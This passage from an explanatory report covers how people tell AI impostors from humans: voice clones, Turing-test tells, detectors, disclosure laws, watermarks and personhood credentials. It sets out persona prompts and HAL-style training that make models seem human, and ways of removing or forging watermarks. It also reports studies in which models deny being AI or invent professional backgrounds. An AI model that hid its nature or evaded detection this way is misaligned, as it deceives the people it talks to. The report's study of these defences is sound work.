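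Suppose a caller claims to be someone's daughter, and is equally likely to be the daughter or a clone. If the listener performs as people did in VIPBench, hearing the voice as hers raises the chance that it really is her from 50% to only 54%:

0.69 / (0.69 + 0.59) ≈ 54%

The chance would rise to 73% if the alternative were another woman of similar age and background using her own voice. Recognising a voice is therefore reasonable evidence that the caller is not an ordinary impostor, but almost no evidence that the voice is not a clone.

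A parent might do better than these listeners, who could name the first speaker in only about a fifth of trials. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two different people. Familiarity makes it easier to recognise a daughter who has a cold or is calling on a bad line, but it might also lead a parent to overlook a clone's small mistakes.

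## How long tells last

A tell is a difference between machines and people, so it can disappear when either of them changes. An impostor can instruct the machine to avoid it, a developer can train it away, and a newer model may not have the fault that caused it. People can also pick up a machine's habit until it no longer stands out. Publicity speeds up these changes because developers and impostors also read articles about tells such as em dashes.

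### One prompt, many tells

Writing an instruction is the quickest method. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reproduce the persona prompt that Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. It deals with most of the cues that people look for in text:

- **Punctuation:** The model must never end a sentence with a full stop, and must avoid apostrophes in shortened words and characters that are awkward to type.
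- **Length:** Most replies should have fewer than five words.
- **Knowledge:** The character doesn't know much about the world and speaks only American English.
- **Surroundings:** Software fills in a city and the current time, and the model should guess if someone asks about the weather.

Writing such a prompt requires no technical skill or access to the model's internal workings, and an impostor who learns of a new tell can add a line about it the same day.

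### Training a model to seem human

A prompt can lose its hold in a long conversation, whereas training changes how the model writes by default. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, give the clearest demonstration, because they turned the tells from a Turing test into a training target. They worked from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games:

1. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. GPT-5 then picked the human in each game and gave three to five reasons. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had judged the same games live.
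2. Software grouped the 2,735 reasons by meaning, and a language model condensed them into 32 traits, such as keeping replies brief and casual.
3. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, without seeing the other conversation from the same game.
4. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, gave each trait a weight. The weighted ratings correctly classified 77.5% of conversations that the regression had not used. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights barely reduced this, to 77.1%.

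The score for a conversation is:

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + … + (weight₁₆ × rating₁₆) − 2.66

A score of 0 means that the witness is equally likely to be a human or a machine. Other scores convert to a probability like this:

probability of being human = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Small typing errors and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
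| Lower-case texting style | +0.47 |
| Impatience, or ending the chat quickly | +0.26 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Suppose a witness gets a middling 3 on all 16 traits. The weights add up to about 0.425, so the score is (3 × 0.425) − 2.66 ≈ −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% probability of being human. If the same witness gets a 5 for brevity, the score rises by 2 × 1.37 to about 1.36, and the probability rises to 80%. If the witness also gets a 5 for slang, the probability falls to 72%.

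Slang has a negative weight, but that does not make it a sign of a machine. Each weight describes a trait's link to whether the witness was human when the other 15 ratings stay the same, and people who use slang also tend to write briefly and in lower case. Nearly half of the machine witnesses also had the persona prompt, which called for slang and for asking questions back. Both traits have negative weights, which may reflect that one teenage persona rather than machines in general. Nine of the 16 weights are negative, although GPT-5 had proposed every trait as a sign of a human. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights are not a universal measure of how human someone seems.

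They then used the score to train seven open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Eight language models wrote 12,600 conversations between a doctor and an invented patient, and GPT-5 rated the patient's side of each. The training method, direct preference optimization, used pairs of conversations about the same patient with clearly different scores. It made each model more likely to write like the higher-scoring conversation and less likely to write like the other. All seven models' scores rose, and large models did not gain more than small ones. Training all seven took 48.5 hours of processing on specialised chips, which a small company could easily afford.

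People tested only one of the trained models, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Sixty-nine online participants played a doctor and chatted side by side with two chatbots playing the same patient. They then said which seemed more human and how sure they were. A chatbot earned a full point if the participant was certain it seemed more human, and each chatbot earned half a point for a tie. The trained model earned 61.8% of the available points, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o mini 34.3%.

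The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weak. Hasan and colleagues report no significance test, and judging by the numbers of comparisons, only 108 of the 326 were between the trained model and its untrained version. The participants also knew that both partners were chatbots and had no person to compare them with, so the result doesn't show that the trained model could pass for human.

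The training's largest effect was on brevity, which also had the largest weight. Since the score penalised natural phrasing, brevity may account for much of the improvement, and an impostor could get the same brevity from one line in a prompt. HAL matters more as a method, because a developer with enough labelled conversations can find tells that nobody has named and train against all of them at once. Hasan and colleagues, who have put their best model online for anyone to download, acknowledge that others could use the method for deception and that they have no direct way to prevent this.

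### What general progress removes

Developers fix some tells without trying to make machines seem human. Early models repeated themselves, wrote nonsense and miscounted letters, and voice systems were slow to answer. These faults annoyed ordinary users, so companies had good reason to remove them.

A tell that users like, or at least don't mind, can survive many generations of models. For example, in the conversations that Hasan and colleagues generated for training, GPT-5's patients scored −3.72 on average, which was less human than the −2.69 of the older LLaMa-3.1-405B. GPT-4.1 scored −5.38, lower than its smallest version at −4.00. The score is higher mainly for short, careless messages, which a company selling an assistant has little reason to aim for. As models improve, an impostor can use a more capable one, but may still have to suppress the model's thoroughness and good manners.

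### When people sound like machines

As with the em dash, a tell becomes less reliable when people use it more often. Suppose that 60% of machines use a certain phrase during a conversation, but only 5% of people do. If 10% of partners are machines, someone who uses the phrase is a machine 57% of the time. If people copy the phrase until 20% of them use it, that figure falls to 25%. Sensitivity (d′) for a judge who relies on the phrase alone falls from 1.9 to 1.1.

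In podcasts, only some of the words that chatbots favour have become noticeably more common. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared how often speakers on science and technology podcasts used each word after ChatGPT's release with an estimate of how often they would have used it otherwise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 15 showed a credible change. Of the 12 words that changed most, 11 became more common and one, "underscore", became less common.

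Podcasters sometimes read from scripts, which a chatbot may have written. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoided that problem by studying unscripted speech, and found a moderate increase in only some of the words AI overuses. The rise in "delve" was not significant. It also cautions that some of these words may already have been growing more common, and that nobody can observe how people would have spoken without language models.

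In writing, people can take on a model's style more directly, by putting its words under their own names. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews research showing that people who write with a model's help end up with similar styles, even when they use models from different companies. It also cites a finding that students who struggle with writing are more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing before they used AI tend to add their own thinking. A reader who treats a polished, generic style as proof of a machine may therefore wrongly accuse weaker writers most often.

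During a conversation, people seem to shift their wording towards a chatbot's about as much as they would towards another person's. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found this by analysing real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, and also found that the models shifted towards their users' wording far more than people do. This could hide a model's habits from someone who writes casually, though close mimicry might itself become a tell if people learned to notice it.

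Larger claims have much less support. Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, describes a theory that customers gradually adapt to the pace and logic of service chatbots. Researchers have not yet tested the theory, so it is not evidence that people have changed.

### Publishing a tell

Most people can use a tell only if someone explains it to them, but the explanation also reaches people who want to remove it. Hager and colleagues faced this problem with their benchmark, which tests how well software can pick out the human in Jones and Bergen's games. They analysed the software's mistakes in detail but withheld the list of cues, because developers could use it to tune their systems.

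Secrecy can't achieve much here. HAL draws on the same 557 games and publishes all 32 traits, along with the weights for the best 16. Masum Hasan co-wrote both papers. Hager and colleagues have also made the conversations public so that others can test their software, and they acknowledge that someone could use the conversations to train models that are harder to detect.

A secret cue may still help a platform that checks accounts with its own software, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to answer an unexpected message.

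### Can software take over?

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, picked the right witness 89% of the time after reading both conversations from a game in the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the live human judges. Older chatbots did no better than guessing, with GPT-4 right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%.

The chatbots owed most of their success to machines without a persona:

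| Judge | Right when the machine had a persona prompt | Right when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 93% |
| People | 40% | 69% |

The persona misled the chatbots much as it misled people, although the chatbots still scored slightly above chance. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. According to Hager and colleagues, such detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, and a prompt that changes the character's manner may not change that predictability much.

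Chatbots did much worse as judges in a study from Paris Cité University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* and covered in the news in October 2026. Seven chatbots, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could each ask hidden partners up to ten questions before deciding whether they were human. The chatbots recognised only three AI participants in 98 tests, according to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026).

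*KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that models were caught in three of 238 tests, but that total includes conversations with people. The numbers fit a design in which each of the seven judges met 20 people once (140 tests) and seven models under two prompts (98 tests). The models were caught in 6.1% of tests, which would be 3 of 49, when they had a minimal prompt to hide that they were AI, and in none when they had detailed instructions about personality, short answers and small mistakes.

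The chatbot judges clearly leaned towards answering "human", and they also rated the machines as more likely to be human than the people, at 88% against 78% on average. Lowering the threshold for answering "AI" would therefore have led them to mistake many people for machines too. They often asked about feelings and memories, and most often based their verdicts on whether the personality seemed authentic and the emotions believable. Live human judges have made the same mistake. When the chatbots correctly identified a machine, it was mainly because its answers were too structured and uniform.

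This is consistent with the better results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Those models are newer, could compare each machine with a person, and had been told that exactly one of the two was human.

A program trained on labelled examples has a different advantage, which HAL shows particularly well. Hasan and colleagues used the same language models in two ways. In one test, a model read both conversations from a game and picked the human. In the other, it only rated a single conversation on the 32 traits, and the regression decided what the ratings meant:

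| Language model | Picks the human itself | Rates the traits, with the regression deciding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 74% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, did worse than guessing on its own, but a regression using its trait ratings was right 74% of the time. The model could recognise the traits but evidently drew the wrong conclusions from them. The regression was fitted using labels that showed which witnesses were machines, so it could learn whether each trait suggested a human or a machine in these games. The classifier in the study of undisclosed AI teammates was also trained with such labels.

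That advantage depends on the machines staying the same. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA is crude, but it doesn't write like the language models GPTZero was trained to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may also have benefited from familiarity, because they are newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on those machines' writing.

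A classifier can also fail in a new setting. Hasan and colleagues tried their score on 146 practice conversations between doctors and cancer patients, half with a human patient and half with GPT-3.5 playing the patient. The human scored higher in about 91% of possible pairings. But the human patients averaged −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16% probability of being human. The original cut-off of 0 would have misclassified many of them as machines.

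Developers can retrain detectors on output from newer machines, but an impostor can also train a model against a detector. HAL does this with its own score, rewarding output that scores as human. Anyone who can repeatedly submit text to a detector could, in principle, use its verdicts the same way.

The accuracy of GPTZero, an up-to-date detector, fell from 89% to 77% when it had to classify one witness at a time. At the lower accuracy, if 10% of partners were machines and it made mistakes equally often with people and machines, only about 28% of those it labelled machines would actually be machines.

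### What it costs to remove a tell

Some tells should last longer than others because an impostor has to give something up to remove them. Nobody seems to have measured these trade-offs, so the ranking here is inferred from how researchers have disguised machines and where the disguises have failed.

| Cost of removal | Tell | How an impostor can remove it | What the impostor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
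| Nothing | Em dashes, favourite words, flawless spelling | Add an instruction or edit messages automatically | Nothing |
| Nothing | Instant replies in text | Delay each message | Almost nothing, because the program can talk to other people meanwhile |
| Some usefulness | Long, thorough answers | Keep replies very short | Room to explain and persuade |
| Some usefulness | Knowing too much | Pretend not to know | The chance to pose as an expert |
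| Some usefulness | Constant warmth and agreement | Act bored or curt | Some of the other person's trust |
| Abilities not yet available | An unconvincing face and body on a long live call | Use an avatar that moves and reacts like a person | Not yet possible, so the impostor must avoid such calls |
| Abilities not yet available | No local ties that anyone can confirm | Build real relationships in a real place | Not yet possible without human help |

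How much usefulness a machine loses by hiding a tell depends on its task. A machine playing a bored teenager loses nothing by saying "idk" in a five-minute game. A machine posing as an investment adviser has to explain the investment and answer questions about it, so it can't rely on short replies or feigned ignorance. Reply length and knowledge should therefore be more useful cues when the supposed person has a job to do.

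Live video could soon move up the table, since avatars are improving quickly. An impostor can also refuse a video call, which is only weak evidence because many people dislike them.

Local ties are useful only if someone can check them. Hager and colleagues print a pair of conversations from the San Diego games in which one witness named a hiking trail and a beach, and the other recommended a taco restaurant in Chula Vista. One of the two was a machine. A model can easily name a real place, but it can't arrange for a neighbour to confirm meeting it there last week. A fraud ring with human members could send one of them to a meeting or put one on a video call, and use a machine to write all the messages.

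## Labels, watermarks and proof of being human

When behaviour doesn't reveal whether a partner is a human or a machine, people can look for evidence supplied on purpose. A developer may have kept a recognisable habit in the machine (a signature), or the machine or the company running it may state that it is an AI (disclosure). Software may find a hidden pattern in the text or sound (a watermark). The partner may hold a *personhood credential*, which is digital proof that an issuer has verified the holder is a real person.

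| Method | Who must cooperate | Who can read it | Does it work live? | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signature | The developer, and whoever writes the prompt | Anyone who knows what it means | Yes | The partner is a person, or a machine without the signature |
| Disclosure | The developer or the company running the machine | Anyone who notices and understands it | Yes | The partner is a person, or a machine that hides what it is |
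| Watermark | The developer, and whoever runs the detector | Software, usually with a secret key | Seldom, because chat messages are short | A person wrote the text, the model had no watermark, or someone reworded the text |
| Personhood credential | The person, an issuer and the platform | The platform, which can show other users the result | Yes, if the platform checks | The partner is a machine, or a person who has no credential |

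The first three methods mark machines. As long as some machines go unmarked, any unmarked partner could be one, and the unmarked machines will mostly be those set up to deceive. A credential marks people instead, so a machine posing as a person has to obtain a credential rather than just omit a mark. But people without a credential then come under suspicion.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares several of these methods by who has to do the work. A label is easy to add, but a fraudster can omit it, and a phone call has no screen to show it on. A watermark may require the user to know that a detector exists, have access to it and understand the result.

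### What the law requires

Five laws in force in December 2026 deal with machines that people might take for human:

| Law | Whom it binds | When it requires a notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | From the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the partner is an AI |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses an automated online account to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote | Disclosure protects the user of the bot from liability |
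| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for users known to be minors |
| Maine's chatbot law | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer may be misled |
| China's interim measures | Providers of human-like interactive AI services | During use, with extra reminders at certain moments |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty covers only direct contact, so it does not apply when a person copies messages from a chatbot and sends them by hand.

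Providers have a separate duty to mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video with watermarks or similar marks that software can detect. An amendment to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has only just passed. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the European Union's AI Office has sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

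On 10 June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to do so another way and may face more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

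Companies can consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, about that duty. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists notices that the guidelines treat as inadequate, including a sentence in the terms of use, a watermark, and the statement "I am a digital assistant", which doesn't make clear that the assistant is an AI. If a user asks whether the system is an AI, it must clearly say so.

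None of the five laws requires a machine to write or sound like one. The EU rules come closest, in two ways. Their duty to answer truthfully governs the machine's own behaviour, though not its style. They also exempt the provider from giving a notice if the machine's behaviour, such as a robotic voice, makes it obvious that it is an AI.

Relying on this exception would be risky for a provider. The Commission wants it read narrowly, and the test is whether a reasonably well-informed and observant person would recognise the AI. According to AKOS, the provider of a generally available system must also consider older people, children and people with disabilities. They may not recognise a voice as artificial even when an engineer would.

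The American laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to deceive them about a sale or an election. The law is sometimes described as a general duty to disclose, including by Gausen and colleagues, but it doesn't protect someone who chats for months with an undisclosed bot that sells nothing and never mentions politics.

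Under the text of SB 243 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), the operator of a companion chatbot must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human. For users the operator knows to be minors, the text published by the law firm Sidley requires disclosure in every case, along with a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

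Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. It also lists the law's exclusions, such as chatbots used only for customer service. A customer-service bot that callers mistake for a person may therefore fall outside both California laws if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

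Maine's law would probably cover that bot. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the consumer receives a clear notice. The company's intentions don't matter, and a breach counts as an unfair trade practice.

Five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, confirms that they took effect on 15 July. SESEC, a European standards project in China, says the measures require providers to tell users clearly that they are interacting with an AI and not a natural person. Providers must also remind users of this, for example in pop-up windows, when they first use the service, log in again or show signs of relying on it too much.

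The draft's scope depended on which services counted as human-like. It covered AI that communicates and thinks in ways similar to humans and engages in "emotional interaction". Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this could mean only companion apps or nearly every chatbot.

These laws work best on companies that authorities can find and fine. A fraud ring that already breaks the law is unlikely to add a notice to its messages.

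### Whether a machine admits it when asked

Asking "are you an AI?" is free and requires no special software. Some developers have published rules for how their models should answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know, even when a company has given it a persona with another name. Because the rule covers only sincere questions, Claude may answer in character when a user has asked it to play a human throughout a story and so already knows the truth.

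Gausen and colleagues tested whether models disclose that they are AIs when asked. They put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six text models under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. They counted an answer as disclosure only if the model clearly identified itself as an AI, so dodging the question and claiming to be human both counted as failures.

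| Instructions | How often text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, except for Hume's EVI |
| Be a person, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane | Less than half the time for most models |
| Be that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Be that person and never say you are an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

The second row is the most worrying for ordinary products. Most of the models stopped giving a straight answer when told to be Jane, even though that instruction didn't tell them to hide anything. A company could write such a prompt to make its support bot friendly, without meaning to deceive customers.

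When the researchers began the prompt with "Always disclose you are AI when asked" but the rest of it told the model to hide what it was, disclosure stayed below 25%. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old. None was a Claude model, so the results can't show whether Anthropic's rule works. Each test was also a single question in English, while a suspicious person might ask several times.

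GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text, while for Hume's EVI, which of the two produced more disclosure depended on the instructions. *RealityTest*, from the same institute, found that speech models often failed to disclose even without instructions to hide anything.

Professional personas also make models less likely to acknowledge being an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open models four questions about their knowledge and expertise, starting with how they had acquired it. With no persona, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional persona, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models given the neurosurgeon persona described medical school and years of operations.

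These percentages are not comparable with those from Gausen and colleagues, because Diep never asked the models directly whether they were AI. A model could therefore leave out that it was AI without denying it. The omission could still mislead, because a patient who asks where a surgeon trained is unlikely to think of asking whether the surgeon is a machine.

Diep then changed the neurosurgeon prompt in three ways:

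| Change to the prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

General advice to be honest did little, perhaps because a model can play an honest neurosurgeon without disclosing that it is an AI. The specific instruction helped much more, though its effect on disclosure ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often. A company that wants its persona to be truthful about being an AI therefore has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

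The value of a denial depends on how often machines admit to being machines. Assume that 10% of partners are machines and that people always answer truthfully. If machines admit it 99% of the time, a partner who claims to be human has only a 0.1% chance of being a machine. If they admit it half the time, the chance is about 5%. In the text tests, machines instructed to hide that they were AI admitted it at most 1.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance is 9.9%, almost the same as before asking. An admission is much stronger evidence, since few people pretend to be AI.

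Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model by rewarding honest answers in training, training against prompts that suppress them, or adding a filter that detects questions about whether the model is human and corrects the reply. Questions about a role would not trigger disclosure, so an AI companion could say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

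They argue that a company using the model could remove a label but not this kind of disclosure. That seems too optimistic. The company's software passes messages between the model and the user, so it could intercept the question and reply "no" without sending it to the model. Anyone with an open model could also train it not to disclose. Built-in disclosure would still catch careless operators and those who rely on a prompt alone to suppress it, and these may be most operators.

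The researchers also considered a safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any machine identify itself. The phrase would be easy to remember, but it wouldn't help people who had never heard of it, and an impostor would know which words to block.

People also have to ask whether they are talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges seldom asked outright, even though they knew that a machine was present. Someone who hears a relative's cloned voice pleading for ransom money is even less likely to think of asking.

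### How a text watermark works

A watermark marks a model's text whether or not anyone asks if a machine wrote it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. The division changes with the previous token and looks random to a reader.

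For example, a model has written "See you at the" and is about to choose the next word. The software multiplies the weight of each green word by 7.4 and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%:

| Next word | Colour | Original probability | Probability with the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| station | red | 40% | 11% |
| pub | green | 30% | 62% |
| gate | red | 20% | 6% |
| airport | green | 10% | 21% |

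The chance of a green word rises from 40% to 83%, and all four words make sense, so the reader notices nothing. If the model had written "Happy New", it would almost certainly choose "Year" whatever its colour. Predictable text therefore carries a weaker watermark than text with many possible continuations.

To check a message, a detector with the key works out the colour of every token and counts the green ones. If the lists split the vocabulary in half, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green. The detector's score measures how far the count is above that:

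z = (green tokens − 0.5 × T) / √(0.25 × T)

Here T is the number of tokens. If 70% of the tokens in a marked text are green, the average score is 0.4 × √T:

| Length of text | Average score | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens (one short message) | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 25 tokens | 2.0 | about 2% |
| 100 tokens | 4.0 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 400 tokens | 8.0 | practically none |

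A single chat message is therefore nearly useless for detecting a watermark. A platform that checks millions of users needs a score of about 4 to avoid falsely accusing many people, and reaching that score takes around 100 tokens, or 75 words. That is probably more than GPT-5 wrote in a typical 15-minute game against Jones and Bergen's judges. Short replies make a machine harder for both watermark detectors and human judges to identify.

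Rewording weakens the watermark because each token's colour depends on the token before it, so changing one word can alter its own colour and that of the next. If a paraphrase leaves only a quarter of the original pairs of neighbouring tokens intact, the share of green tokens falls from 70% to 55%. The average score for a text of T tokens is then 0.1 × √T, which reaches 4 at 1,600 tokens.

In experiments, paraphrasing makes watermarks harder to detect but does not always prevent detection. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people rewrite watermarked text. The detector still found the watermark, but it needed 800 tokens on average with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Chats rarely contain that much text, though essays can.

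Google uses a more elaborate method, SynthID, on text from its Gemini models. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, could also make this watermark much harder to detect. The impostor can automate the rewording by running each message through a second model that has no watermark.

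An attacker can also forge a watermark, which could make a person's message look like a machine's. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) sent a model many requests, at a cost of less than $50, and worked out enough of its watermark's hidden rules to forge or remove the watermark. Their forgeries and removals succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

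Even a perfect watermark identifies the source of the words, which may not be the conversation partner. If someone uses a chatbot to polish an awkward message, the message would be flagged even though a person sent it and means what it says. A fraudster running an open model can leave the watermark out.

Speech contains much more data per second than text, so it has more room for a hidden watermark, but the watermark must survive compression and changes of format. Gausen and colleagues note that synthetic speech is still hard to detect in streaming audio because so little time and computing power are available during a call. Watermarks are more useful for checking a recording afterwards.

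### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to mark people instead in *Personhood credentials*. Their design assumes that a machine can't pass as a person face to face and can't break modern cryptography. It works like this:

1. A person proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real. They might appear in person or show an official document.
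2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then issues one, which the person keeps on a phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns but differs from the one any other website gets.

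The website can therefore limit each person to one account and stop someone it bans from immediately returning under another name, without learning who the person is. Even if the issuer and several websites pooled their records, they should not be able to connect the person's activities.

The best-known scheme in use is World, formerly Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. People get a World ID after a metal sphere called an Orb photographs their irises to check that they have not enrolled before. About 12 million people had enrolled by May 2025, when the dating app Tinder was preparing to try World ID in Japan. The European Union instead requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can confirm facts about its holder and supports pseudonyms, though its main purpose is to prove identity.

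Privacy is the most obvious objection. The cryptography hides what people do with a credential, but to get one they must give an issuer sensitive evidence such as iris scans, and they can't change their irises after a leak. Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting such data in March 2024. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete data it had collected there, finding that offers of cryptocurrency had undermined people's consent. A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to its critics.

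Credentials can exclude people as well. Some have no documents, live far from an enrolment office, or object to the process on principle. How much harm this does depends on how common the credentials become, as a simple calculation shows. It assumes that 10% of partners are machines and that 2% of the machines have obtained a credential:

| Share of people with a credential | Chance that a partner with one is a machine | Chance that a partner without one is a machine |
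|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 35% |

When few people have credentials, lacking one is almost no evidence that a partner is a machine. It becomes a reason for suspicion once most people have them, but even then about two thirds of the partners without one are human. A platform that blocked everyone without a credential would shut these people out.

Lending credentials is a more basic problem for someone in a chat. The credential shows that a real person enrolled and that the account has access to the proof, but not who is writing. An owner can sign in and let a program write the messages, or sell the credential to a stranger. In May 2023, press reports described a black market in China where people could buy World IDs for as little as $30.

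Adler and colleagues recognise that credentials can be stolen or transferred, and an issuer can respond by periodically checking that the user is still the owner. World, for example, can compare a user's face with a picture taken at enrolment. Frequent checks make lending harder but are a nuisance, and the program can take over again once the owner has passed one. The privacy protections also make misuse harder to detect, because if nobody can connect a person's accounts, nobody can see that one credential is in use on fifty websites at once.

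Credentials are better at limiting how many accounts someone can run than at verifying a particular conversation partner. A spammer who wants a million accounts on one platform would need a million people's credentials, which would cost $30 million at $30 each, while a romance fraudster needs only one credential.

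## Should developers keep machines recognisable by their behaviour?

Several writers have proposed going further than the disclosure laws and making machines recognisable to anyone who talks to them. The argument for building in a signature rests on five premises:

1. People have a strong interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a machine.
2. They can't reliably tell without help.
3. A signature would let them tell.
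4. Developers can keep the signature in place.
5. The cost is acceptable.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone could agree that people deserve to know they are talking to a machine and still think that a spoken notice is enough, or that the most dangerous machines would never carry a behavioural signature.

### Three proposals

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law requiring designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and that identify themselves at the start of every interaction. The name comes from a British law of 1865 that made someone walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh thought the old law too strict but shared its aim of warning the public while a technology was new. He accepted that society might repeal his law too.

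*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) quotes a forerunner of the design requirement, the principle that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". In Walsh's milder example, he asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, and it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" this.

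Walsh also compared his law to California's rule that toy guns on public display must be clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. An officer can recognise a toy by its colour, without having to ask. But a robber who wants a toy to look real can paint it black, and someone who wants to pass a machine off as human can similarly disguise its behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much harsher measures. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people" and urged governments to outlaw making them or passing them along. He feared that such machines would exploit people's fears until democratic consent meant little. He proposed a watermark like the pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. Phones, computers and televisions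 would detect it and interrupt with a warning, and anyone who disabled it would face severe penalties.

Dennett's plan would spare people from having to recognise machines themselves, but it relies on a watermark, which is hard to fit in a short chat message. Some readers also saw a conflict with his philosophy, in which it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs if that helps to predict what it does. Others replied that a system can have beliefs in this sense without being a person, so a ban on machines posing as people is consistent with his view.

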